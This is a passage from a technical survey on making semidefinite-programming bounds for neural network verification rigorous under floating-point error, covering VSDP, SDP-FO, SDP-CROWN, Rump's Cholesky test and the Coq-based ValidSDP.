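The proof starts from the equations, which give C • X − b · y = D • X for any feasible X. If D has eigenvalues λₖ and unit eigenvectors qₖ, then D • X is the sum of the s terms λₖqₖᵀXqₖ. Each qₖᵀXqₖ lies between 0 and x̄, so no term is below min(0, δ) · x̄.

For DeepSDP, D is the slack matrix and X the moment matrix. The signs are reversed because DeepSDP maximizes an output, so the theorem's lower bound becomes an upper bound on that output. Applied literally, the theorem adds more to the bound than the repair above does. A moment matrix ξξᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖ξ‖², so x̄ must be at least as large as the greatest ‖ξ‖², and the theorem then multiplies x̄ by s. For the neuron, the theorem adds 9τ where the repair adds 3τ, and for a 403 × 403 matrix the ratio can reach 403. Replacing s · x̄ with a bound on the trace of X, the sum of its diagonal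 entries, removes the excess. The repair also requires less because B² has to cover only real runs of the network, while x̄ has to cover every matrix that the relaxation admits.

Often no finite x̄ is known, and the theorem then requires δ ≥ 0. Jansson and colleagues achieve this by changing the problem and solving it again. If δ is negative, they replace C by C − εI, where ε is twice the size of the violation. A solution of the new problem should satisfy D ⪰ εI, so an error smaller than ε no longer produces a negative eigenvalue. They then check D against the original C. If the check fails, they add four times the new violation to ε and try again, then eight times, and so on. The loop stops when δ is nonnegative, the solver reports the changed problem infeasible, or the number of attempts reaches a limit. In this back-off, the user claims a slightly weaker bound so that the slack matrix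 is positive definite with a margin. Jansson and colleagues advise treating x̄ as unknown rather than inserting an unreasonably large value, whose product with δ would loosen the bound unnecessarily.

According to *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices*, the method works even if the approximate primal and dual solutions are infeasible, and low accuracy only makes the bounds looser. A separate program can compute the bounds from the solver's output.

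### VSDP and its results on a standard library

VSDP is a MATLAB package that implements these results. One of its functions computes a rigorous bound from the multipliers, another computes the opposite bound from the matrix variable, and a third proves that a problem has no solution. All three use INTLAB, an interval arithmetic toolbox. The 2018 version accepts output from MOSEK, SDPT3 and several other solvers.

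The loss of accuracy can be tiny. On the linear program with optimal value 8, where SDPT3 returned a dual value of 7.999999987362062, Härter and colleagues obtained a verified lower bound of 7.999999987362060. When the solver fails, the verified bound is weak. Jansson and colleagues give an SDP with 3 × 3 matrices whose optimal value is exactly 0. SDPT3 reported normal termination with values of −0.992 and −0.984, which roughly agree but are both wrong. VSDP's lower bound of −0.98373 was valid but almost 1 below the optimum, and it found no finite upper bound.

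Jansson and colleagues tested VSDP on 85 problems from SDPLIB, a collection of SDPs from control, graph theory and structural design. VSDP produced a rigorous lower bound for all 85 and proved that each has a strictly feasible solution on the multiplier side. This took a median of 4.5 percent of the solver's time. The upper bound took 2.4 times as long as the solve. It was infinite for one badly conditioned problem and for 32 ill-posed problems, which an arbitrarily small change to the data can make infeasible. For problems that were not ill-posed, the two bounds typically agreed to a relative accuracy of 4.9×10⁻⁷. The solver, SDPT3, gave no warning for 27 of the 32 ill-posed problems.

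The medians hide a wide spread, as these timings in seconds show:

| Problem | Solver | Bound from multipliers | Bound from matrix variable | Relative gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch8 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 1.8×10⁻⁷ |
| gpp100 (ill-posed) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 35.9 | no finite upper bound |
| control9 | 239 | 636 | 390 | 0.045 |
| equalG11 | 591 | 844 | 896 | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
| thetaG51 | 3,688 | 45 | 6,593 | 0.014 |

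For control9 and equalG11, even computing the bound from the multipliers took longer than the solve, probably because VSDP had to solve modified problems to get it.

A safety proof needs only the bound from the multipliers. The bound from the matrix variable is useful because it indicates how much better the relaxation could do, but the proof doesn't depend on it. DeepSDP therefore needs only the bound that takes less computation, which was also the one obtained for all 85 SDPLIB problems. This is encouraging, but SDPLIB contains no neural networks, so the success rate may not carry over.

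On the software's web page, Jansson writes that "safety comes almost for free" and reports rigorous results for quantum chemistry problems with up to 20 million variables. The claim about safety matches the median in the table, though not every row. The quality of the bounds still depends on the solver. Härter and colleagues ran VSDP on 255 problems and found that poor approximations led to unsatisfactory bounds, although users can tell from a large gap that something went wrong.

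### SDP-FO: minimizing the repaired bound directly

If every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound after correction for its violation, an algorithm can minimize the repaired bound directly, without solving an SDP in the usual sense. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* to build a verifier called SDP-FO, aiming more for scale than for rigour. By their estimate, an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. SDP-FO's memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

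SDP-FO begins with presolve bounds, lower and upper bounds on each neuron computed in advance, and uses them to shift and scale every input and activation into [−1, 1]. The sum of the objective and all constraints, each weighted by its multiplier, is then a quadratic function of the N scaled values x:

    c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½ xᵀH(λ)x

Here λ stands for all the multipliers, and c, g and H are affine in λ. Let M(λ) be the matrix with 0 in its top-left corner, g along the rest of its first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Dathathri and colleagues also add the constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1, which hold after the scaling, with multipliers κᵢ, and a multiplier κ₀ for the constant entry 1. The dual problem is then to minimize c(λ) + ½ Σ κᵢ subject to diag(κ) − M(λ) being PSD.

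The PSD condition is the expensive part, and the repair removes it. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) is −τ, adding τ to every κᵢ makes the matrix PSD. This raises the objective by ½(N + 1)τ, so the problem becomes

    minimize  c(λ) + ½ Σ (κᵢ + τ)   subject to  λ ≥ 0, κ ≥ 0

with τ = 0 if the matrix is already PSD. Only sign constraints remain, and an algorithm can enforce them by replacing negative numbers with zero. With all the κ's except κ₀ at zero, the objective is the formula d + τB² with B² = N + 1, once Z is half of the matrix above. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same optimal value as the SDP, so the reformulation loses no precision at the optimum.

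At each step, SDP-FO estimates the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue, uses it to find a direction that lowers the bound, moves λ and κ in that direction, and sets negative values to zero. Every iterate gives a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time. In practice, stopping early loosens the bound only slightly. On ten MNIST examples small enough for MOSEK, SDP-FO's bounds were on average 0.10 looser than MOSEK's, whereas the distance from MOSEK's bounds to the best attack found was 0.80.

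### The eigenvalue estimate errs on the unsafe side

The guarantee for every iterate assumes the exact smallest eigenvalue. SDP-FO estimates it with the Lanczos method, which multiplies the matrix by vectors without ever storing it. Each product takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network.

For a symmetric matrix A and a vector v of length 1, vᵀAv is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of A, so it cannot be lower than the smallest one. Lanczos takes a starting vector v, forms Av, A²v and so on, and computes the lowest value that any length-1 combination of these vectors gives. Until it has converged, its estimate is therefore too high. A true eigenvalue of −0.003 may appear as −0.002, which makes τ too small and the reported bound too low. This can make the bound false, whereas multipliers that have not converged only make it weaker.

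This is harmless while the algorithm is searching, because a slightly wrong direction only slows it down. For the final bound, Dathathri and colleagues switch to a full eigendecomposition with SciPy's `eigh` routine. The full decomposition takes 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds per iteration with Lanczos, and 2 hours on a decoder network.

Their measurements show that the full decomposition is worth the extra time. For one CIFAR-10 network, its bounds differed from the Lanczos bounds by 0.14 on average. The verifier accepts an image when the bound is below zero, so a shift of this size can change the verdict. With about 10,000 activations, the factor ½(N + 1) is about 5,000, so an eigenvalue error of only 3×10⁻⁵ is enough to cause a shift that large.

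The full decomposition is still not a proof, because SciPy's routine also works in floating point and returns eigenvalues without error bounds, and the matrix it receives already contains rounding errors. In double precision, the eigenvalue error for a matrix of this size with norm 1 might be around 10⁻¹², which would move the bound by about 5×10⁻⁹. In single precision, which many GPU programs use, an error of one unit roundoff (6×10⁻⁸) would move it by 3×10⁻⁴. Errors of this size would rarely matter next to the margins in these experiments, but the decomposition does not prove that they are this small. SDP-FO lacks a proven lower bound on the eigenvalue, and adding one would leave the rest of the method unchanged.

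For networks whose matrices are too large to decompose even once, Dathathri and colleagues point to existing error bounds for Lanczos that hold with high probability over a random starting vector. These bounds leave a small, known chance of a false claim, even in exact arithmetic.

### Accuracy in 2020 and now

SDP-FO could prove much more than earlier verifiers about networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. On MNIST, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, it verified 87.8 percent of test images for a convolutional network, compared with 0.4 percent for a linear-programming relaxation. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 95.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, SDP-FO verified 39.6 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the linear relaxation and an upper limit of 53.0 percent. A single image could take up to 3 hours on one GPU. On a network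 about twice as large, SDP-FO verified 32.8 percent against an upper limit of 64.0 percent, so its bounds were looser on the larger network.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers that solve the full SDP as computationally prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and GPUs. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, its own method verified 63.5 percent of 200 images, against an upper bound of 72.5 percent, and took 73 seconds per image. Three leading verifiers without the SDP-based bound verified between 2.5 and 6 percent.

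The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because SDP-CROWN's experiments limit the total Euclidean length of the change to an image, not the change to each pixel, and because Chiu and colleagues retrained their networks so that small changes to the input have limited effects. The method also does not always match a full SDP. On a small MNIST network, it verified 32.5 percent of images in 2.5 seconds each, whereas BM-Full, which solves an SDP relaxation in low-rank form, verified 53 percent in about 20 minutes each.

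### SDP-CROWN: a bound with no matrix left to check

SDP-CROWN belongs to a family of verifiers that pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer. These verifiers usually enclose the set of allowed inputs in a box. If the true set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times further from the centre than the ball's surface, and the bounds can be looser by the same factor. Chiu and colleagues use a small SDP to derive a linear bound for the ball itself. For a layer of ReLUs whose inputs x lie within distance ρ of a centre x̂, they prove that

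    cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx − ½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ]
    with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0)

for every vector g and every λ > 0. The PSD conditions in their SDP involve only 2 × 2 matrices. Such a matrix is PSD exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are nonnegative, so Chiu and colleagues could solve the conditions by hand and leave only this formula.

The result also has an elementary proof. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) is at most zero, so adding it to cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx cannot raise the value. The sum splits into one term per neuron. Each term is a quadratic function of |xᵢ|, with one linear coefficient for positive xᵢ and another for negative xᵢ, and minimizing each term separately gives the formula.

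For the single neuron on [−1, 1], c = −1 and g = −1/2 with λ = 1/2 give y ≤ x/2 + 1/2, so y ≤ 1. With λ = 0.6, the bound becomes y ≤ x/2 + 0.5084, so y ≤ 1.0084. A poor choice of λ loosens the bound, as in the repair, but here the formula already accounts for the loosening and there is no eigenvalue to compute.

The final bound is therefore valid in exact arithmetic whether or not the search for good values of g and λ has converged. The only remaining error comes from rounding when evaluating the formula and passing the bounds through the layers. Outward rounding can cover both, and no near-singular matrix is involved. The method is less precise than the full SDP because it captures only some of the dependencies between neurons that the SDP represents.

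### Low-rank methods need a certificate from the other side

Working with the moment matrix in factored form also avoids a general SDP solver. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) does this for the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which requires the moment matrix to have no negative entries as well as no negative eigenvalues. The paper writes each neuron's incoming value as a positive part minus a negative part. All products of these parts are nonnegative, so the network satisfies the extra condition. The relaxation is at least as tight as the standard SDP and often exact, but solving it with interior-point methods takes a lot of computation. The paper's method replaces the n × n matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. YYᵀ is always PSD, and the number of unknowns falls from about n² to 2n.

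The factored problem is no longer convex, so an optimizer can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. For the single neuron, take Y with one column and start at x = −0.5. Every nearby input gives y = 0, so the optimizer stops there, and treating its value as an upper bound gives the false claim y ≤ 0. Stopping early would be unsafe even in a convex problem. When the task is to find the largest output, every admissible moment matrix gives a value at or below the relaxation's optimum, so the value from an unfinished search may be too low to be a valid bound. Multipliers give a value at or above that optimum once the user has corrected for their constraint violation.

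A low-rank result therefore gives a bound only when it can be certified with multipliers. Zhang and colleagues use the standard criterion: if some multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions at Y and make the slack matrix S PSD, then YYᵀ is optimal for the relaxation. In earlier low-rank methods, the multipliers at a solution are unique under mild conditions, so one can compute them and test S directly. This uniqueness is lost with the nonnegativity conditions, and the multipliers that the optimizer returns may fail the test even when others would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S.

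That search is itself an SDP, solved with MOSEK. The exact optimality conditions include SY = 0, so S is singular and its smallest eigenvalue can reach zero but not exceed it. Since floating-point solutions rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, Zhang and colleagues relax them by the size of the optimizer's own errors and accept the solution if the computed eigenvalue is nonnegative. The decision therefore depends on a numerical solver working at the boundary, as it does for a DeepSDP user who accepts MOSEK's status.

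The experiments support trusting the certificates. On small random networks with two inputs, where exact methods can find the true answer, the procedure never certified a solution that was not optimal. On the main test network, it certified 95 percent of queries. In 0.075 percent of queries, the bound was right but the search ran out of time. A failed search does not always show that the solution is wrong, since that conclusion requires a condition such as strict feasibility. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* reports that semidefinite relaxations of deep networks can lose strict feasibility.

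The repair would make these bounds rigorous without a better solver. One takes the multipliers the search has found, sets those with the wrong sign to zero, computes the bound they imply, and loosens it to account for the negative eigenvalue of S, using a proven bound on the sum of squares of the variables. The optimality conditions, including SY = 0, then affect only how tight the bound is. The computation needed for the search remains a problem, because its SDP is as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues note that the search can stop as soon as it finds suitable multipliers, and leave a scalable version to future work.

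## Testing positive definiteness in floating point with a proven error bound

Repairing a bound requires a proof that no eigenvalue of Z lies below some −τ, which standard eigenvalue routines do not provide. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can provide this proof if a theorem bounds the total rounding error in advance. Such a theorem exists for Cholesky factorization, which is also faster than computing eigenvalues.

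### Cholesky factorization as a proof

If A = RᵀR for some matrix R, then xᵀAx = ‖Rx‖² ≥ 0 for every vector x, so A is PSD. Cholesky factorization looks for an upper triangular R of this kind and computes it column by column:

    rᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ − Σ rₖᵢrₖⱼ) / rᵢᵢ    for i < j, summing over k < i
    rⱼⱼ = √(aⱼⱼ − Σ rₖⱼ²)            summing over k < j

The number under the square root is the j-th pivot. In exact arithmetic, A is positive definite if and only if all pivots are positive, and a negative pivot means that A has a negative eigenvalue. Factoring an n × n matrix takes about n³/3 additions and multiplications.

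For the neuron on [−1, 1] with d = 1 + t, γ = 1/2 and λ = 1, the pivots are 1/2, 1/2 and t. The factorization therefore succeeds when t > 0 and breaks down when t < 0.

Rounding can change this outcome. When t = −2⁻⁵⁴, the claim is false by about 5.6×10⁻¹⁷. Every entry of Z is still an exact floating-point number, and the true last pivot is −2⁻⁵⁴. But √(1/2) is irrational, so entries of R must be rounded, and in double precision the computed last pivot becomes +2⁻⁵⁴. The factorization therefore completes on a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, so completion alone does not prove that a matrix is positive definite.

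### A bound on how far completion can mislead

Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, proved that the negative eigenvalue in such a case must be tiny. Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix of floating-point numbers, and let tr(A) be its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If floating-point Cholesky factorization runs to completion on A, then the smallest eigenvalue of A is greater than −c, where

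    c = (n+1)u / (1 − 2(n+1)u) · tr(A) + (underflow term)

and u is the unit roundoff. The underflow term allows for results too small for the number format. For n = 1,000 and diagonal entries near 1, it is below 10⁻³¹⁶.

The proof has four steps.

1. Let R̃ be the computed factor. However inaccurate it is, the exact product R̃ᵀR̃ is PSD. Write A = R̃ᵀR̃ + E. The smallest eigenvalue of A is then at least −‖E‖, where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of E.
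2. Each entry of E is the error left by one of the two formulas above. Counting the roundings in each formula gives |Eᵢⱼ| ≤ g‖r̃ᵢ‖‖r̃ⱼ‖, apart from underflow, where r̃ⱼ is the j-th column of R̃ and g = (n+1)u/(1 − (n+1)u).
3. The formula for rⱼⱼ makes the squares in column j add up to aⱼⱼ, apart from rounding. So ‖r̃ⱼ‖² ≤ aⱼⱼ/(1 − g), and the entries of R̃ cannot grow large.
4. Together these give ‖E‖ ≤ g Σ‖r̃ⱼ‖² ≤ g/(1 − g) · tr(A), which is c without the underflow term.

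The proof does not assume that A is PSD. It holds for any order of summation, so users can call a standard library routine. Rump assumes that the hardware and software meet their specifications and that the program stores every intermediate result in the same precision.

The theorem leads to a test for positive definiteness:

1. Compute c, rounding up.
2. Subtract c from every diagonal entry of A, rounding down, to get a matrix Ã.
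3. Factorize Ã, and accept A if no pivot is negative.

If the factorization completes, the smallest eigenvalue of Ã is greater than −c, because Ã has a smaller trace than A. Adding c back to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by c, so A is positive definite.

The constant depends heavily on the precision:

| Size n | Trace | c in double precision | c in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8.9×10⁻¹⁶ | 4.8×10⁻⁷ |
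| 403 | 403 | 1.8×10⁻¹¹ | 0.0097 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1×10⁻⁸ | 6 |

In double precision, c is far below a solver's usual tolerance at the first three sizes and about equal to it at the last. In single precision, the test is of little use except for small matrices.

The first row applies to the neuron. Subtracting c from the diagonal lowers the last pivot from t to about t − 3c. For the false claim, with t = −2⁻⁵⁴, the last pivot becomes about −2.7×10⁻¹⁵. Rounding error is too small to make it positive, so the test rejects the matrix. When the bound is loosened by t = 10⁻¹⁴, the last pivot is about 7×10⁻¹⁵, and the test proves y ≤ 1 + 10⁻¹⁴.

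### Scaling, sparsity and speed

The neuron on [−100, 100] needs a larger back-off. Its Z has a trace of about 50, and raising d by t raises the smallest eigenvalue by only about t/20,001, so the test is certain to succeed only if the back-off t is at least about 10⁻⁹. Scaling Z first allows a smaller back-off. Multiplying row i and column i by the same positive number, for each i, does not affect whether a matrix is positive definite. Rump uses powers of 2, which cause no rounding, to bring every diagonal entry to between 1/4 and 1. This reduces the back-off to about 6×10⁻¹³.

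The formula for c also assumes that every sum has its full number of terms. In a sparse matrix many products are zero, and Rump gives sharper constants that count only the nonzero ones. On a collection of sparse matrices, mostly from engineering, the simple constant was typically 241 times the sharpest one, and a version that uses only the positions of the nonzero entries was 22 times the sharpest. The reduction would be smaller for DeepSDP matrices. Without the repeated nonlinearities, Z links each layer only to its neighbours and to the constant entry. For four hidden layers of 100 neurons, this would reduce c by a factor of about three if the diagonal entries are similar in size.

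The same test can be used to find the τ needed for a repair. If Z + τI passes, no eigenvalue of Z is below −τ, and bisection finds a τ close to the smallest possible. Rump used this method to enclose the smallest eigenvalues of the test matrices, with a median accuracy of more than seven digits. For two matrices of size 90,449, the enclosure did not determine the sign of the smallest eigenvalue. Each test took less than 1 percent longer than a plain factorization.

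The test could also supply the proven eigenvalue bound that SDP-FO lacks. With 10,000 activations and diagonal entries averaging 1, c is about 1.1×10⁻⁸. Multiplied by ½(N + 1), it contributes about 6×10⁻⁵ to the final bound. This is larger than the likely rounding error of a full eigendecomposition, but it is a proven bound. The matrix would take up 800 megabytes in double precision.

### Rounding while assembling Z

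The theorem applies to the floating-point matrix that the routine receives, which usually differs slightly from the exact Z. Interval arithmetic gives a midpoint matrix A and a radius matrix H such that each entry of Z differs from the corresponding entry of A by at most the corresponding entry of H. Each eigenvalue of Z is therefore within ‖H‖ of the corresponding eigenvalue of A.

Rump's version for interval matrices therefore subtracts c + r from the diagonal of A, where r is an upper bound on ‖H‖, such as the largest row sum of H. If interval arithmetic determines every entry of a 403 × 403 matrix to within 10⁻¹⁴, r is about 4×10⁻¹², which is less than c. If a single ordinary factorization of the shifted matrix succeeds, every symmetric matrix in the interval is positive definite, including the exact Z. The test can reject an interval that contains only positive definite matrices. Deciding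 exactly whether an interval contains only such matrices is NP-hard, so a fast test that avoids all false rejections is unlikely to exist.

Another option is to run the factorization in interval arithmetic. Oulamara and Venet (2015), in *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation*, do this to check LMIs that arise in program analysis. They convert the solver's coefficients and the fixed matrices to intervals, compute the linear combination, and factorize the result as LDLᵀ, where L has ones on its diagonal and the diagonal matrix D holds the pivots. They accept if every diagonal entry of D is certain to be positive. This needs no theorem about accumulated rounding error, because the intervals already include it.

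On the neuron, interval LDLᵀ is the sharper test. It takes no square roots, all its operations on this Z are exact, and it accepts any positive t for which 1/2 + t is a floating-point number. On larger matrices, the intervals can widen quickly because elimination replaces aᵢⱼ by aᵢⱼ − aᵢₖaₖⱼ/aₖₖ, and interval arithmetic treats the uncertainties of the four numbers as independent. If the numbers are equal in size and equally uncertain, the result is about four times as uncertain as each of them.

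The 50 × 50 matrix whose (i, j) entry is the smaller of i and j has pivots that are all 1 and a smallest eigenvalue above 1/4. If each entry is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁴, however, plain interval elimination can no longer determine the sign of the pivot by row 25. With Rump's test, c + r is below 10⁻¹¹, and the matrix passes easily. Interval elimination does this badly on few matrices, but a bound fixed in advance avoids the problem altogether.

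### Singular matrices and failed tests

A test that allows for errors of size e must reject a matrix if any matrix within e of it has a negative eigenvalue. A singular PSD matrix always has such neighbours, because subtracting any positive multiple of the identity makes its zero eigenvalue negative. Rump calls verifying semidefiniteness ill-posed for this reason and verifies positive definiteness instead. Higher precision reduces e but never makes it zero. Oulamara and Venet point out that standard libraries cannot even confirm that the zero matrix is PSD.

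At the smallest d that some multipliers attain, Z is singular, so no test of this kind can accept it. A small back-off or the repair avoids this problem, and both loosen the bound by about the same amount. For the neuron at d = 1, the smallest τ guaranteed to pass is about 2c, and the repaired bound is 1 + 3τ, or about 1 + 5×10⁻¹⁵. The back-off that guarantees a pass is also about 5×10⁻¹⁵.

A failed test proves little. Rump proved a converse, that if factorization of A breaks down, the smallest eigenvalue of A is below c. A second test, which adds a similar constant c′ to the diagonal instead of subtracting c, can prove that A has a negative eigenvalue.

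| Matrix factorized | Outcome | What this proves about Z | What follows for the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z − cI | Completes | Z is positive definite | The claim is true |
| Z − cI | Breaks down | The smallest eigenvalue is below about 2c | Nothing |
| Z + c′I | Completes | The smallest eigenvalue is above about −2c′ | The repaired claim is true |
| Z + c′I | Breaks down | Z has a negative eigenvalue | These multipliers do not prove it |

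The network may be safe even in the last row, because other multipliers might prove the claim or the relaxation might be too loose to prove it. Showing that the network is unsafe requires finding an input that violates the claim.

### Validating solvers for program invariants

Researchers in program verification have used this test on solver output for about a decade. *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) addresses the unreliable solver results that led to the false loop invariants described earlier.

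Checking an invariant comes down to proving that some polynomial p is never negative. One way is to write p = zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q is PSD, which makes p a sum of squares. Take p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ and z = (x², y², xy), a standard example that Martin-Dorel and Roux also use. Matching coefficients fixes every entry of Q except two, which must satisfy q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. Choosing q₁₂ = −3 and q₃₃ = 5 gives

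    p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

This is a correct proof, but p is a sum of only two squares and Q is a 3 × 3 matrix, so Q is singular and cannot pass the floating-point test. Choosing q₁₂ = −2 and q₃₃ = 3 gives another Q for the same polynomial, whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.65, and this Q passes easily. The test result can therefore depend on which valid certificate the solver returns.

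A solver's Q satisfies the coefficient equations only approximately. Suppose that Q is s × s and that the coefficients of p and zᵀQz differ by at most δ. Then p = zᵀ(Q + E)z for some symmetric matrix E with entries of at most δ in absolute value, and E cannot lower an eigenvalue by more than sδ. The validation has three steps:

1. Check that every monomial of p occurs among the products of entries of z.
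2. Compute an upper bound δ on the differences between coefficients.
3. Use the Cholesky test to prove that Q − sδI is positive definite.

Martin-Dorel and Roux compare the sizes of the two corrections for s = 1,000 and entries around 1. The correction for rounding in the factorization, c, is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The correction for the solver's inaccuracy, sδ, is about 10⁻⁵ with a typical δ of 10⁻⁸, or about 100,000 times larger. The whole check takes on the order of s³ operations, far fewer than the solve.

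Once the user recomputes Z from the multipliers, DeepSDP has no coefficient equations left to correct, but the solver's residual still requires a margin much larger than c. For polynomials, Roux obtains this margin by padding, which means the solver looks for a Q such that Q − sδI is PSD, where δ comes from the solver's stopping tolerance. The DeepSDP equivalent is to require Z − ηI to be PSD, with η above the largest shift the stopping test allows. For the 403 × 403 example with entries of Z accurate to 2×10⁻⁸, η = 10⁻⁵ would be enough. On the neuron, this padding would raise d by about 3×10⁻⁵.

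Choosing the padding used to depend more on judgment. Oulamara and Venet quote an earlier paper by Roux and Garoche that called it "some kind of black magic". Too little padding makes the test fail, and too much weakens the result or makes the problem infeasible.

Padding cannot help if no positive definite Q satisfies the equations. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that reducing systems of polynomial inequalities to SDPs generally produces degenerate problems, which numerical methods handle poorly. Degeneracy is less of a problem for control programs, because engineers design them to tolerate small errors and their invariants often hold with some margin.

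DeepSDP also has the advantage that, for an input box, Z can always be made positive definite by choosing positive λ's that shrink fast enough from layer to layer, large γ's, and a large enough d. Mixing a small share of this certificate into one with a tight bound gives a positive definite Z and a slightly weaker bound. So a back-off always exists in exact arithmetic, but the one needed in double precision is not guaranteed to be small.

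Some published applications leave out the factorization. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (Gan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses an SDP to find a polynomial that is positive wherever one set of conditions holds and negative wherever a contradictory set holds. The exact constraints require the polynomial to be at least 1 in the first case and at most −1 in the second, which leaves room for error. In its example, the paper bounds the loss from inaccurate coefficients by 6,557 × 0.00005, or about 0.33, and the loss from Cholesky rounding by 2,320 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.002. Both are below 1/2, so the polynomial has the correct signs.

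But the second figure requires a Cholesky factorization that has run to completion. Gan and colleagues assume that it would, because the solver returned the matrix as a solution. Their matrix has fewer than 1,000 rows, so running the factorization would have taken only a moment. A separate symbolic computation confirmed this particular result, but in general, an argument without the factorization still relies on the solver's status.

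### ValidSDP: the test inside a proof assistant

The test also relies on the error theorem and on the program that implements it. Both are easy to get slightly wrong, for example by rounding c in the wrong direction. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can rule out such mistakes. *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) describes a proof of the error theorem in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The proof takes six pages on paper and 5,100 lines in Coq.

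ValidSDP, which Martin-Dorel and Roux first presented in 2017, is a Coq tactic, a command that constructs a proof automatically. The user states a polynomial inequality, and a program outside Coq translates it into an SDP, calls a solver and returns z and Q. Coq then runs the three-step validation on them. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved in Coq that the inequality holds whenever the validation succeeds, so a successful run completes the proof. Errors in the solver or the translation can make the tactic fail but cannot make it prove a false inequality.

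Computing inside a proof assistant is slow. The definitions of matrices and polynomials that are convenient for proofs run inefficiently or not at all. Martin-Dorel and Roux therefore wrote the algorithms in a general form, proved them correct for the convenient definitions, and transferred the correctness result to faster definitions. In 2017 Coq also had to emulate floating-point numbers with integers, which was about a thousand times slower than using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. The tactic usually took ten to fifty times as long as the same procedure outside Coq.

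The benchmarks include optimization problems, inequalities from Flyspeck (the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing) and loop invariants, but no neural networks. For comparison, a tool by Monniaux and Corbineau rounds the solver's output to an exact rational certificate. Its times do not include a formal check of the certificate. This selection gives times in seconds, and a dash means no proof within 900 seconds:

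| Problem | Variables, degree | ValidSDP 2017 | ValidSDP 2023 | Exact rational tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magnetism (optimization) | 7, 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| heart (optimization) | 8, 4 | 38.0 | 16.7 | 268.8 |
| fs890 (Flyspeck) | 6, 4 | – | – | 7.8 |
| ex8_d4 (loop invariant) | 2, 8 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| ex5_d6 (loop invariant) | 3, 12 | 85.3 | 66.8 | – |
| ex5_d8 (loop invariant) | 3, 16 | 324.3 | 353.7 | – |
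| ex6_d6 (loop invariant) | 4, 12 | 502.2 | – | – |
| ex7_d8 (loop invariant) | 2, 24 | – | 83.5 | – |

The exact tool was faster on many small problems and succeeded on fs890, where ValidSDP failed. ValidSDP has the advantage on larger problems, because the numerators and denominators of the exact tool's fractions can become very long. Of the 18 loop-invariant problems, ValidSDP proved seven in 2017 and eight in 2023, while the exact tool proved one. Three of the 18 have counterexamples, and ValidSDP correctly proved none of them.

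For some problems, the 2023 times include slower runs outside Coq. Without the time spent outside Coq, ex5_d8 took about 304 seconds in 2017 and 151 seconds in 2023. Writing a degree-16 polynomial in three variables as a sum of squares takes a 165 × 165 matrix, so these problems are smaller than the DeepSDP example with 403 rows, but by less than a factor of ten.

*Numerical Computations and Proofs* (Roux, 2025), the slides for a habilitation defence in Toulouse, describes the current state of this work. Roux and Martin-Dorel have maintained ValidSDP since 2016, and it runs on Rocq 9.1. In one example, it takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial in three variables with more than 80 terms is nonnegative. Since version 8.11, released in January 2020, Coq has had direct access to the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which makes individual operations about 100 times faster. Adding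 this access required care, because details such as signed zeros could have made the logic unsound.

The mathematical limits have not changed. Roux notes that validation often fails without padding, and that purely numerical methods do not work when the feasible set has an empty interior. When the interior is empty, the slides suggest rounding the solver's matrix to an exact solution instead.

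## Certificates in exact arithmetic

On the strictest view, a proof is a finite list of rational numbers that anyone can check without rounding. The check uses only integer arithmetic, so it needs no tolerance, no error theorem and no assumptions about how a processor rounds. The solver can still work in floating point, because the check applies only to the solver's output.

DeepSDP suits exact arithmetic unusually well. Every stored weight and bias is a floating-point number and therefore an exact fraction. In single precision, for example, a weight of 0.1 is stored as 13421773/134217728. No equation links the multipliers, so a user can round each one separately, keeping any required sign, and then compute Z exactly.

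Rounding the solver's multipliers to shorter fractions makes the exact check faster, and when Z is nearly singular, it sometimes turns a failed certificate into a valid one. The rounding is optional because the unrounded multipliers are also exact fractions.

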